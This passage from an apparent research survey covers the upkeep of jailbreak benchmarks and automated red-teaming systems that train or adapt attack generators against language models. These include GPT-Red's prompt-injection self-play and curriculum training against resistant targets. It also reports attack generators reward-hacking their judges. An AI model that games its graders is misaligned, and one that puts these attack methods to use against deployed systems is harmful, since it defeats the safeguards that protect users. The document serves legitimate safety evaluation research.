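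This route works even if the maintainers have moved on to other work, but separate copies can become inconsistent. The research nonprofit FAR AI, for example, keeps its own copy of HarmBench, which it made to get the R2D2 model working.

JailbreakBench relies more on a central collection. Its maintainers decide which submitted attacks, defences and models appear on the leaderboard. Everyone therefore sees the same results, but the leaderboard stops growing if the maintainers stop processing submissions.

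Because the artifacts include the responses, anyone can rescore old attacks with a better judge without rerunning them. This is useful because judges also become outdated. HarmBench's main judge is built on Llama 2, a 2023 model, and HarmBench measured the judge's accuracy on responses from models of that period. Its error rate on a 2026 model's responses could be quite different.

Old code can also stop working. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to run the code of 31 safety benchmarks on jailbreaks, prompt injection and false statements by models, all published between November 2022 and November 2024. Only 39% ran without changes. Two researchers tried each benchmark separately and the study counted the better result, which raises the figure.

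One cause was code that used OpenAI's software library without specifying a version. When OpenAI changed the library, the code broke, and each user had to fix it. Chu and colleagues warn that different fixes could lead to different scores. A paper that reports a HarmBench score in 2026 should therefore describe any changes to the code.

### When they were last updated

The table gives the latest changes on record.

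| | HarmBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Latest numbered version | 1.0, 26 February 2024 | 1.0.0, 13 June 2024 |
| Code | 5 August 2024 | 4 April 2025 |
| Stored results or artifacts | 27 February 2024 | 6 November 2024 |

Most of these dates come from Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software. Some of its records are old. For example, it last checked JailbreakBench's artifact collection on the day of the change listed in the table, so the collection may have changed since.

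Other evidence suggests a long pause in updates to HarmBench. In February 2024, Mazeika and colleagues planned to add more models, generators and behaviours "over the next few weeks". *Expanding HarmBench* (2025), a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that a member of the organization behind the benchmark said it had no follow-up planned but welcomed others to extend the work. In May 2026, SourcePulse's *HarmBench by centerforaisafety* rated the project inactive and dated its last change to "1 year ago". If SourcePulse rounds down to whole years, that label is consistent with a last change in August 2024.

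JailbreakBench version 1.0.0 added new judges and defences, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of jailbreakbench*. Scores from earlier versions may therefore come from a different judge, so any comparison has to include the version used.

Neither project is known to have published scores for the leading models of 2026. HarmBench's published results cover models available in early 2024, and the documented models for JailbreakBench's leaderboard are its original four. Anyone who wants current scores has to run the tests or look for separate studies, which may use different settings.

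### What people still use

Researchers still use both benchmarks, but often only parts of them. In May 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face showed about 30,200 downloads of JailbreakBench's list of behaviours, although nobody had updated the list since September 2024. In June 2026, Hugging Face's *Classifiers for red teaming evaluation in HarmBench* showed about 13,500 downloads of the main judge, 1,050 of the second judge and 41 of the judge for image behaviours. One program can download the same file many times, so these are not counts of users, but the 41 downloads suggest that few people run the image tests.

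Recent papers show the same pattern. The study of PAIR by Maple, Kumar and Tapwal took only a judge and 100 behaviours from HarmBench. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reproduced only attacks whose papers reported results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench. It then compared them on AdvBench, the older list with many near-duplicates, using models as recent as GPT-5.1. An old list can stay in use because earlier papers used it, even when a better one exists.

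A claim that researchers "tested a model on HarmBench" can therefore mean anything from a full run to a test on 100 of its requests with a different attack and judge. Developers' reports are no more uniform. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies and examined public evidence on ten leading models, including the system cards in which companies describe their safety tests. It credited HarmBench with standardizing an important part of safety testing, but found no single protocol that covered several aspects of safety and that developers applied consistently across the ten models.

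Wide use also doesn't show that a benchmark is well maintained. In the study by Chu and colleagues, benchmarks had more citations relative to their age if their authors were prominent or the code ran immediately, but not if the code met higher programming standards.

### Why few developers update their benchmarks

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks for *Between Rigor and Reality* between November 2025 and January 2026. Four of the developers worked in industry and one in academia, and their work covered evaluation methods, mental health, bias and toxicity, human well-being, and differences in values.

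Only one of the five regularly updated a published benchmark. He gave each dataset an estimated expiration date and treated its development as a recurring cost. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and did not plan to, even though the group knew about data leakage and saturation. They cited the time and money required and the lack of incentives. One had meant to maintain his benchmark but lost motivation because he couldn't tell whether anyone was using it.

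The participants from industry said they relied on internal tests for decisions about products. These tests drew on red-teaming, user logs and feedback, and changed constantly. Such tests can stay current because each deployed product supplies new failures, but outsiders rarely see the tests.

A sample of five people, recruited mostly through the researchers' own contacts, can't show how common these views are, and none of the five listed jailbreaks as their focus. But their account plausibly explains why a benchmark can have thousands of downloads and no recent updates. Maintainers can't learn what users need from a download count, and downloads don't fund the work. Li and colleagues suggest that a standards body such as NIST could collect usage information and pass it on to developers.

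### Private, dated and refreshed tests

Keeping the items private, as the MLCommons benchmark does, makes it harder for developers to patch models against them and keeps them out of web data. HarmBench's held-out behaviours are public, so they lack this protection.

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between private and public benchmarks. They conclude that secrecy alone is not a long-term defence, but their sample had only four private benchmarks, too few to rule out a sizeable benefit. Secrecy also does more to prevent leaks than saturation, because the best models will still tie on a hidden test that is too easy.

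Secrecy also limits outside checking. Chouldechova and colleagues were able to find flaws in a set of supposedly harmful requests because they could read them. In a private test, such flaws may survive unless an auditor looks for them. Secrecy is also incomplete, because testing a model that runs only on a company's servers requires sending the prompts to that company.

A compromise is to publish some items and hide others of the same kind. Outsiders can inspect the public items, and a growing gap between scores on the public and hidden items suggests that developers have trained on the public ones. Akhtar and colleagues recommend rotating hidden subsets and making other regular updates.

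Dated releases take less work. The maintainers freeze and number each version, and researchers state the version with every score they publish. *HarmBench Results (1.0)* (2024) is a public file of test cases and results from the first run, so researchers can compare new results with those the team had in February 2024. Version numbers make clear which test someone ran, but they don't make an old test harder.

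Refreshing the items can do that, but it breaks the link between years. If one model scores 10% on the 2025 items and another scores 20% on the 2026 items, the second may be less safe or may have faced a harder test. Refreshed items should also give similar rankings each time. Deniz and colleagues measure this as

stability = (1 + τ)/2

where τ is the rank correlation between two independently generated versions of the test. If there are no ties, stability is the share of model pairs that both versions put in the same order. A τ of 0.67 gives a stability of about 0.84, so roughly one pair in six would change places.

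Stable rankings can still be of little use to a buyer, so Deniz and colleagues also calculate discrimination, the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than one percentage point. They combine stability and discrimination in a harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. For example, a stability of 0.9 and a discrimination of 0.1 give a combined score of 0.18.

Choosing items that separate today's models also tends to remove prompts that every model refuses, because they don't affect the ranking. A later model might comply with those prompts, so developers need to keep them to check for weaknesses that return.

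Testers can link one year's scores to the next by running some of the same models on both versions. If the first model in the example above scores 25% on the 2026 items, the second model's 20% is the better result on the same test. This works only while the earlier model remains available. Anyone with a copy of Vicuna or Llama-2 can keep running it, but a company can withdraw a model it offers only as a service, leaving testers only its stored responses to the old items.

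## Systems that write new tests for each model

New test items keep a benchmark current, but every model still gets the same ones. A system can instead take a goal and a target model, then write and revise its own tests. PAIR and TAP already do this for single behaviours, but each search starts without information from earlier ones. Newer systems retain that information, either by training the generator or by recording which attacks worked.

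### NVIDIA's pipeline

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) describes a generator that writes tests for any goal a tester can state in a sentence. Earlier trained generators mostly learned from classifiers that recognize offensive or criminal content. These classifiers would probably miss other failures, such as code that relies on a nonexistent software package.

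Training has six steps:

1. The tester states the goal in plain language, for example "Make the target give a recipe for lemon cake."
2. A large language model, Qwen3-235B, writes specific examples of the goal (a vegan lemon cake, a three-tier lemon cake), ways to disguise a request for it, and a rubric for judging responses.
3. A program puts the goal, one example and one disguise into instructions for the generator, a much smaller model called Qwen3-8B.
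4. The generator writes a test case, and the target responds.
5. A judge applies the rubric. The reward is 1 if the test case succeeded, 0 if it failed, and −0.2 if the output was so badly formatted that the program could not find a test case in it.
6. Reinforcement learning adjusts the generator so that outputs with high rewards become more likely.

The researchers asked for 100 examples and 20 disguises per goal, so one sentence from the tester can produce 2,000 different sets of instructions. They used 36,220 sets in training.

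In step 6, the generator writes five test cases from the same instructions, and the program compares each reward with the average of the five. If the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and −0.2, the average is 0.16. The successful test case's reward is 0.84 above the average, so the generator becomes more likely to write similar ones. The other four rewards are below the average, so test cases like those become less likely. If all five test cases fail in the same way, their rewards are equal and the generator learns nothing from them.

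This generator adapts to a target only during training. Afterwards, it writes each test case without seeing any replies and does not revise it after a refusal. Running it on a new model therefore tests whether what it learned from the training target transfers.

### Results on held-out goals

Most of the training goals were kinds of offensive text, such as insults and threats. Padmakumar and colleagues held back a second set of goals, mostly about code, including malware and non-existent packages. For these, they switched the judge to detectors from garak, an open-source program that scans models for vulnerabilities. The detectors mostly search a response for fixed patterns.

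The version that did best in validation succeeded with an average of 85% of its test cases across the training goals, compared with 33.89% for Qwen3-8B before training. It reached 29.35% on the held-out goals, compared with 20.87% before training. The best version trained against a different target reached 37.8% on the held-out goals. Validation used only the training goals, so the version selected was not the best on new ones. Success on some held-out goals also peaked early in training and then fell, which suggests that the generator was overfitting to the training goals.

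The judge changed along with the goals, so the drop from 85% to 29.35% doesn't measure how much of the generator's skill failed to carry over to other goals. For the training goals, the final judge used the same rubrics that had supplied the rewards, and the generator may have learned to satisfy those rubrics specifically.

The garak detectors also produce both false negatives and false positives. The malware detector missed code in languages it had no patterns for. It also flagged some responses in which the target refused the request but supplied related code. Padmakumar and colleagues say that only a security expert could judge how dangerous such code is.

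On some held-out goals, both the trained and the untrained generator scored zero because step 2 had changed the goal. For example, one detector looked for a link inside an image, but the generated instructions didn't mention an image. These zeros don't measure the target's safety, so the tester has to check that the generated instructions still match the original goal.

### Exploiting the judge and losing variety

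In an earlier experiment, Padmakumar and colleagues trained generators on one goal at a time, using a garak detector as the reward, and saw generators learn to exploit the detector, a form of reward hacking. Some test cases asked for a script without specifying what it should do. Because the malware detector looks for code, a harmless script would earn the full reward.

They found no significant examples after switching to many goals and written rubrics. The variety of rubrics may provide part of the protection, since a trick that works on one may fail on another. Keeping the detectors out of training also helps, for the same reason that HarmBench uses a separate judge for the search.

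The other common failure is a loss of variety, as in Perez's question-writing model. Padmakumar and colleagues measured variety by converting each successful test case into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averaging the similarity of every pair:

similarity(i, j) = (e_i · e_j) / (|e_i| |e_j|)

Here e_i and e_j are the lists for two test cases. The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and near 0 if the texts are unrelated. A lower average similarity means more variety. For example, three test cases with pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 have an average of 0.7.

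By this measure, the trained generators' successful test cases were slightly less varied than the untrained model's, but among the trained generators, the more successful ones also tended to be more varied. The researchers then added a reward for differing from a set of reference prompts. This improved both variety and success on the held-out goals in one configuration, but in the configuration that had previously worked best, training collapsed and the generator became nearly useless. Each result comes from a single run, so chance may explain part of the difference.

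### Training on one target and testing on another

Padmakumar and colleagues trained generators against Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Mixtral-8x22B, then tested them on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. The choice of training target would hardly matter if models shared all their weaknesses, whereas a generator would fail on every target except its own if they shared none.

The results are between these extremes. On the training goals, generators trained against other models transferred less well to Gemma than to Qwen3-8B, so some of Gemma's weaknesses may be specific to it. This pattern did not appear on the held-out goals.

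This is weak evidence for model-specific weaknesses. The results come from single runs, and the generator was a trained copy of Qwen3-8B, so it may be better at writing prompts that work on that model. A generator built on Gemma might show the opposite pattern.

### AutoRedTeamer's library of attacks

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts without training a model. It keeps a library of attacks and a record of how each has performed.

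One agent expands the library by searching for recent papers on jailbreaks and scoring them for novelty and reported success. It writes code for the promising methods and tests it on part of HarmBench. If an attack succeeds less than 30% of the time, the agent revises it. The library began with four attacks, including PAIR and a template by a well-known jailbreak writer, and the agent added eight.

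A second agent runs the tests. For each request, it looks up similar earlier requests and each attack's success rate, cost and number of uses, then chooses an attack. It can apply several attacks in sequence. A separate check replaces test cases that no longer match the subject.

Zhou and colleagues used this system in two settings. In the first, they gave it 240 HarmBench requests, which is the number of standard and contextual behaviours in the test set. The behaviours were fixed, and the system chose how to attack each one. They used GPT-4o as the judge, so their results are not comparable with those of Mazeika and colleagues, who used HarmBench's classifier.

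| Method | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | Mixtral 8x7B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Model calls per test case | Calls in preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRedTeamer | 82% | 69% | 96% | 28% | 9–16 | 82 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 67% | 76% | 96% | 2% | 3–258 | 60,000 |
| TAP | 60% | 66% | 88% | 5% | 632–762 | None |
| PAIR | 60% | 53% | 81% | 4% | 25–27 | None |
| The expert's template | 63% | 37% | 91% | 14% | Not counted | Not counted |

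AutoDAN-Turbo also collects strategies, but only for wording prompts. Its preparation adds 250 calls to each of the 240 requests, while AutoRedTeamer's adds less than one. AutoRedTeamer therefore needed far fewer calls, although it did worse on GPT-4o.

On Claude, the fixed template beat all three adaptive methods other than AutoRedTeamer. AutoRedTeamer's library included that template, which may partly explain its lead on Claude. In an experiment on Llama, AutoRedTeamer's success rate was 75% with only the human-written attacks, 78% with only the attacks its agent added, and 82% with both. Each figure has a margin of error of about five points, so the agent's attacks clearly work on Llama but may not improve much on the human-written ones. The experiment doesn't show what the agent's attacks contributed on Claude.

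In the second setting, the system received only the names of 314 categories from the AIR taxonomy, a classification of AI risks. It divided each category into possible scenarios, wrote requests for them, and used those requests to attack the target. This means a person doesn't have to write the behaviours, as HarmBench and JailbreakBench both require.

Zhou and colleagues compared AutoRedTeamer with AIR-Bench, a fixed set of human-curated prompts for the same categories. On Llama 3 8B, the success rate was 21% with AIR-Bench and 90% with AutoRedTeamer. But AutoRedTeamer rewrites or replaces requests that fail, so its final set consists largely of requests that worked. If a system could try ten requests for each place in the test, and each had the same 21% chance of success, just over 90% of the places would end with a success, even though the requests were no better than those in AIR-Bench.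 The 90% is good evidence that the model has many weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how often the model fails on a typical request.

To compare variety, Zhou and colleagues plotted successful test cases from three randomly chosen categories by meaning. AutoRedTeamer's test cases were more spread out than PAIR's and closer to the human-curated prompts. PAIR is a weak baseline for variety because it is designed to pursue one behaviour at a time.

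They also warn that the system may find narrow exploits that work on only one model, and that generalizing from these could give people a false sense of security. That is a problem for research on models in general, but a developer testing its own product still needs to know about weaknesses unique to its model.

### GPT-Red and self-play

OpenAI's GPT-Red adapts both by learning during training and by revising its attacks during a test. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) trained it mainly for prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that an agent reads) and less for jailbreaks, so most of its results apply to HarmBench's behaviours only by analogy.

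Its training method is self-play, in which the generator and the models it attacks, called defenders, learn at the same time. A round works as follows:

1. The program selects a task, a defender, a harmful goal, and one place where the attack may go, such as a search result.
2. The generator tries attacks on the defender, reads the results and revises, then submits a final version.
3. The program checks that the attack follows the rules. An invalid attack earns nothing.
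4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place.
5. The generator earns a reward if the attack achieved its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task, so it can't do well by refusing everything.

An attack stops earning rewards once the defenders learn to resist it, so the generator has to find another. In a smaller experiment, the generator's success rate repeatedly fell as a defender improved, then recovered as the generator changed its approach.

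Revising its attempts also helps an attacker that hasn't been trained. Wallace and colleagues compared an untrained attacker making independent queries with the same attacker making the same number of queries in sequence, able to read each result. It succeeded more often in sequence, especially when it had more queries.

In early versions of GPT-Red, the generator often settled on a narrow class of attacks when it faced a single defender. To prevent this, the researchers used many defenders, each resistant to different attacks, so that no single approach worked on all of them. In one run, they trained a generator against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks it found for each on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer. This is more direct evidence of model-specific weaknesses than NVIDIA's comparison, because it involves the same attacks on different models. But the training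 pushed the generator toward differences between the defenders, so the result doesn't show how common such weaknesses are.

The generators also exploited errors in the automatic graders. In one task, the defender's rules banned emojis and symbols, and the generator asked for a reply in Chinese. The grader recorded a violation, although the defender had done nothing harmful. Wallace and colleagues report that their attacker models commonly exploited such ambiguous cases.

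They added checks to prevent some other false successes. For example, they rejected any jailbreak prompt that already contained the forbidden material and only asked the model to transform it, such as by translating it. Without this rule, a generator could earn rewards for attacks that give the user nothing new.

### Testing GPT-Red on unseen targets

Wallace and colleagues wanted GPT-Red to work on any target. Their main comparison used scenarios from the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), with GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human competitors with a single attack and better when it could query the defender, but GPT-Red did best.

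In another test, both models tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stopped making progress while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also achieved all three of its goals against an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office.

These are good tests of whether GPT-Red can handle new scenarios, but they provide less evidence of how well it attacks new target models. GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained against OpenAI's earlier models, and the target models named in the results are also OpenAI's. A model from another company might have weaknesses that GPT-Red was never trained to find.

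OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a new exercise based on the competition, GPT-Red's average success rate on GPT-5.6 was below 4%, lower than on any of the earlier models in the comparison. HarmBench's R2D2 resisted GCG far better than it resisted other attack methods, so GPT-5.6 may likewise resist GPT-Red's attacks better than others. GPT-5.6 also resisted the competition's human-written attacks, which is evidence of broader resistance, but those attacks were written for earlier models.

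Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, later attacked two GPT-5.6 models with their own small generator. Single attempts succeeded 69.6% of the time on GPT-5.6-Luna and 18.3% on GPT-5.6-Terra. These figures don't contradict OpenAI's, because the tasks were different and the models may differ from the version that Wallace and colleagues tested. But they show that a low score against one strong generator isn't a general measure of safety.

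### When every attempt fails

Reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from, and a very resistant target may not provide any. Yin and colleagues express the problem with a formula. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, and the program compares attempts in groups of K, the probability that a group contains both a success and a failure is

Λ = 1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

When K is 5 and s is 0.3, this is 83%, so most groups are useful. If s drops to 0.001, it is 0.5%. If s is zero, no group is useful, however many the program collects.

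Yin and colleagues solve this with a curriculum, training the generator on a weaker target before moving to stronger ones. Before each move, they check that the generator succeeds at least occasionally against the next target. The table shows the share of 560 test cases in which at least one of ten attempts succeeded.

| Training targets, in order | Success on GPT-5.6-Luna | Success on GPT-5.6-Terra |
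|---|---|---|
| The final target only | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | 1.4% | – |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | 87.5% | – |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | – | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | 93.8% | 45.0% |

Learning to defeat GPT-5-nano was very good preparation for attacking Luna, but learning to defeat GPT-4o-mini barely helped. A weak model is therefore useful for training only if some of its weaknesses are similar to the next target's. A tester who trained directly on Terra would have recorded a 0% attack success rate and might have concluded that Terra was safe.

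If ten attempts on Terra were independent and each had an 18.3% chance of success, at least one would succeed in 87% of cases. The observed rate is 45.0%, so either some cases are much harder than others or the generator's ten attempts are too similar.

In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) use versions of a single target instead of different models. They start with a version that rarely refuses and restore its refusals in five steps, moving to the next step when the generator's average score reaches 60 out of 100. This requires access to the target's parameters, so an outsider can't do it with a commercial model.

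They tested the method on two open models, using requests about dangerous chemicals, explosives and drugs. When they trained a separate generator for each behaviour, the curriculum had a higher average success rate than both alternatives in all 12 comparisons. Its average success rates ranged from below 1% to 61%.

They also trained generators on eight behaviours at once and tested them on 39 new ones. Generators trained with the curriculum succeeded 44.2% of the time on Gemma 4 31B and 54.3% on gpt-oss-120b. An earlier method, which gives partial credit when an attack makes a harmful answer more likely, did better, at 60.0% and 62.8%. Training directly on the target reached 7.0% on Gemma but 56.4% on gpt-oss-120b. The easier behaviours in a mixed set may serve as a curriculum for the harder ones, which would explain why a special sequence of targets matters less in this setting.

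Lack of variety was a problem for this method too. Training normally includes a penalty that keeps the generator close to its original behaviour. Without it, the generator's choices became almost completely predictable in two of three runs, but average scores were about the same, so a tester who looked only at scores would have missed the problem.

Gpt-oss-120b provided both the rewards and the final scores, so the generators could have learned to exploit its errors. When Burzyński and colleagues had other models judge a sample of the responses, pairs of different judges agreed on 77.7% to 89.6% of the verdicts. Other judges tended to give lower scores when gpt-oss-120b was the target, which suggests it may favour its own responses.

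### What transfers between models

Burzyński and colleagues evaluated each generator only on the target it had trained against, so they showed transfer between behaviours but did not test transfer between models. Yin and colleagues found that the generator they had trained against Terra also worked on six other models without further training. On GPT-6-Luna, at least one of ten attempts succeeded in 47.3% of cases, slightly more than on Terra.

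On another of the six, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, the figure was 35.5%. It rose to 82.3% after Yin and colleagues continued training the generator against that model. The transferred generator had missed more than half of the cases that the adapted one could break, so the transfer test greatly underestimated the model's vulnerability. Some of the gain could have come from extra training of any kind, since they did not compare it with the same amount of extra training on another target.

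Unlike a stored test case, which can't change, a trained generator can carry general skills over to a new model. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) reports an experiment on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B with a system that learns which combinations of instructions produce successful attacks. In one configuration, a system moved from one model to the other kept 86% of the success rate of a system trained on the new model. In another configuration, it kept 98%.

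Strings of optimized tokens transfer to other models much less well. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), GCG strings written for individual tasks succeeded 61.3% of the time on Qwen3-4B, the model they were optimized on. The same strings succeeded 24.7% of the time on the larger Qwen3-32B and 1.9% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It distinguishes data-specific prompts, which tend to transfer because they exploit patterns in the text that most models learn from, from model-specific prompts, which exploit a peculiarity of one model and include most of GCG's. If this is right, fluent requests transfer better because many models have learned from similar text.

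How well an attack transfers also depends on which model it was found on. In the public competition, the 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model, but none of the attacks that had worked on the much weaker Qwen3 VL 235B succeeded on Opus. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) also found that templates discovered on other open models were much less successful on a model with 120 billion parameters. A shared suite should therefore be more useful across the field if it is built from attacks on strong models, since attacks on weak models may reveal little about the strongest ones.

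### Comparing scores from different tests

What two scores have in common depends on what the system keeps fixed.

| System | Stays fixed | Adapts | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padmakumar and colleagues | Goals, generated examples, disguises and rubrics | The generator, during training | About 45 hours on 16 processors for the best version in validation |
| AutoRedTeamer | The judge, and either 240 requests or 314 category names | The choice of attacks, the wording and, in the second setting, the requests | 9–16 model calls per HarmBench request |
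| GPT-Red | The goal, the place for the attack and the rules | The generator and defenders in training, then each attack during a test | About as much compute as reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model |
| Yin and colleagues | Training tasks, instructions and learning method | The generator, over a sequence of targets | One training run per target in the sequence |
| Burzyński and colleagues | Behaviours and judge | The generator, as the target's refusals return | About $50 for one behaviour, $200 for several |

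If a system succeeds on 30% of behaviours for one model and 50% for another, the second model may be less safe, or the search may have gone better. One solution is to standardize the procedure instead of the prompts, with the same initial generator, amount of training and number of queries for every model. HarmBench already does this with PAIR, which takes little compute. A trained generator would need a separate training run for each model, and the outcomes of these runs vary. For one behaviour, three identical runs of the method by Burzyński and colleagues had success rates from 0% to 26%. A ranking based on one run per model could easily reverse on a second run.

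Another solution is to save the tests written for each model and run them all on every model. Suppose a system searches equally hard for tests against two invented models, Ash and Birch, and finds 20 successful tests for each. The tests written for Ash also work on Birch 15 times out of 20, while those written for Birch work on Ash only 5 times. On the combined set of 40, Ash fails 25 and Birch fails 35. These numbers don't measure how often either model fails in general, because the system kept only successful tests, but they do show that Birch did worse than Ash on the same prompts.

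This works only for the models included in the search. If a tester later gives the 40 prompts to a third model, Cedar, none will have been written to target its weaknesses. Cedar will have an advantage over the other two until the tester runs the search on it as well.
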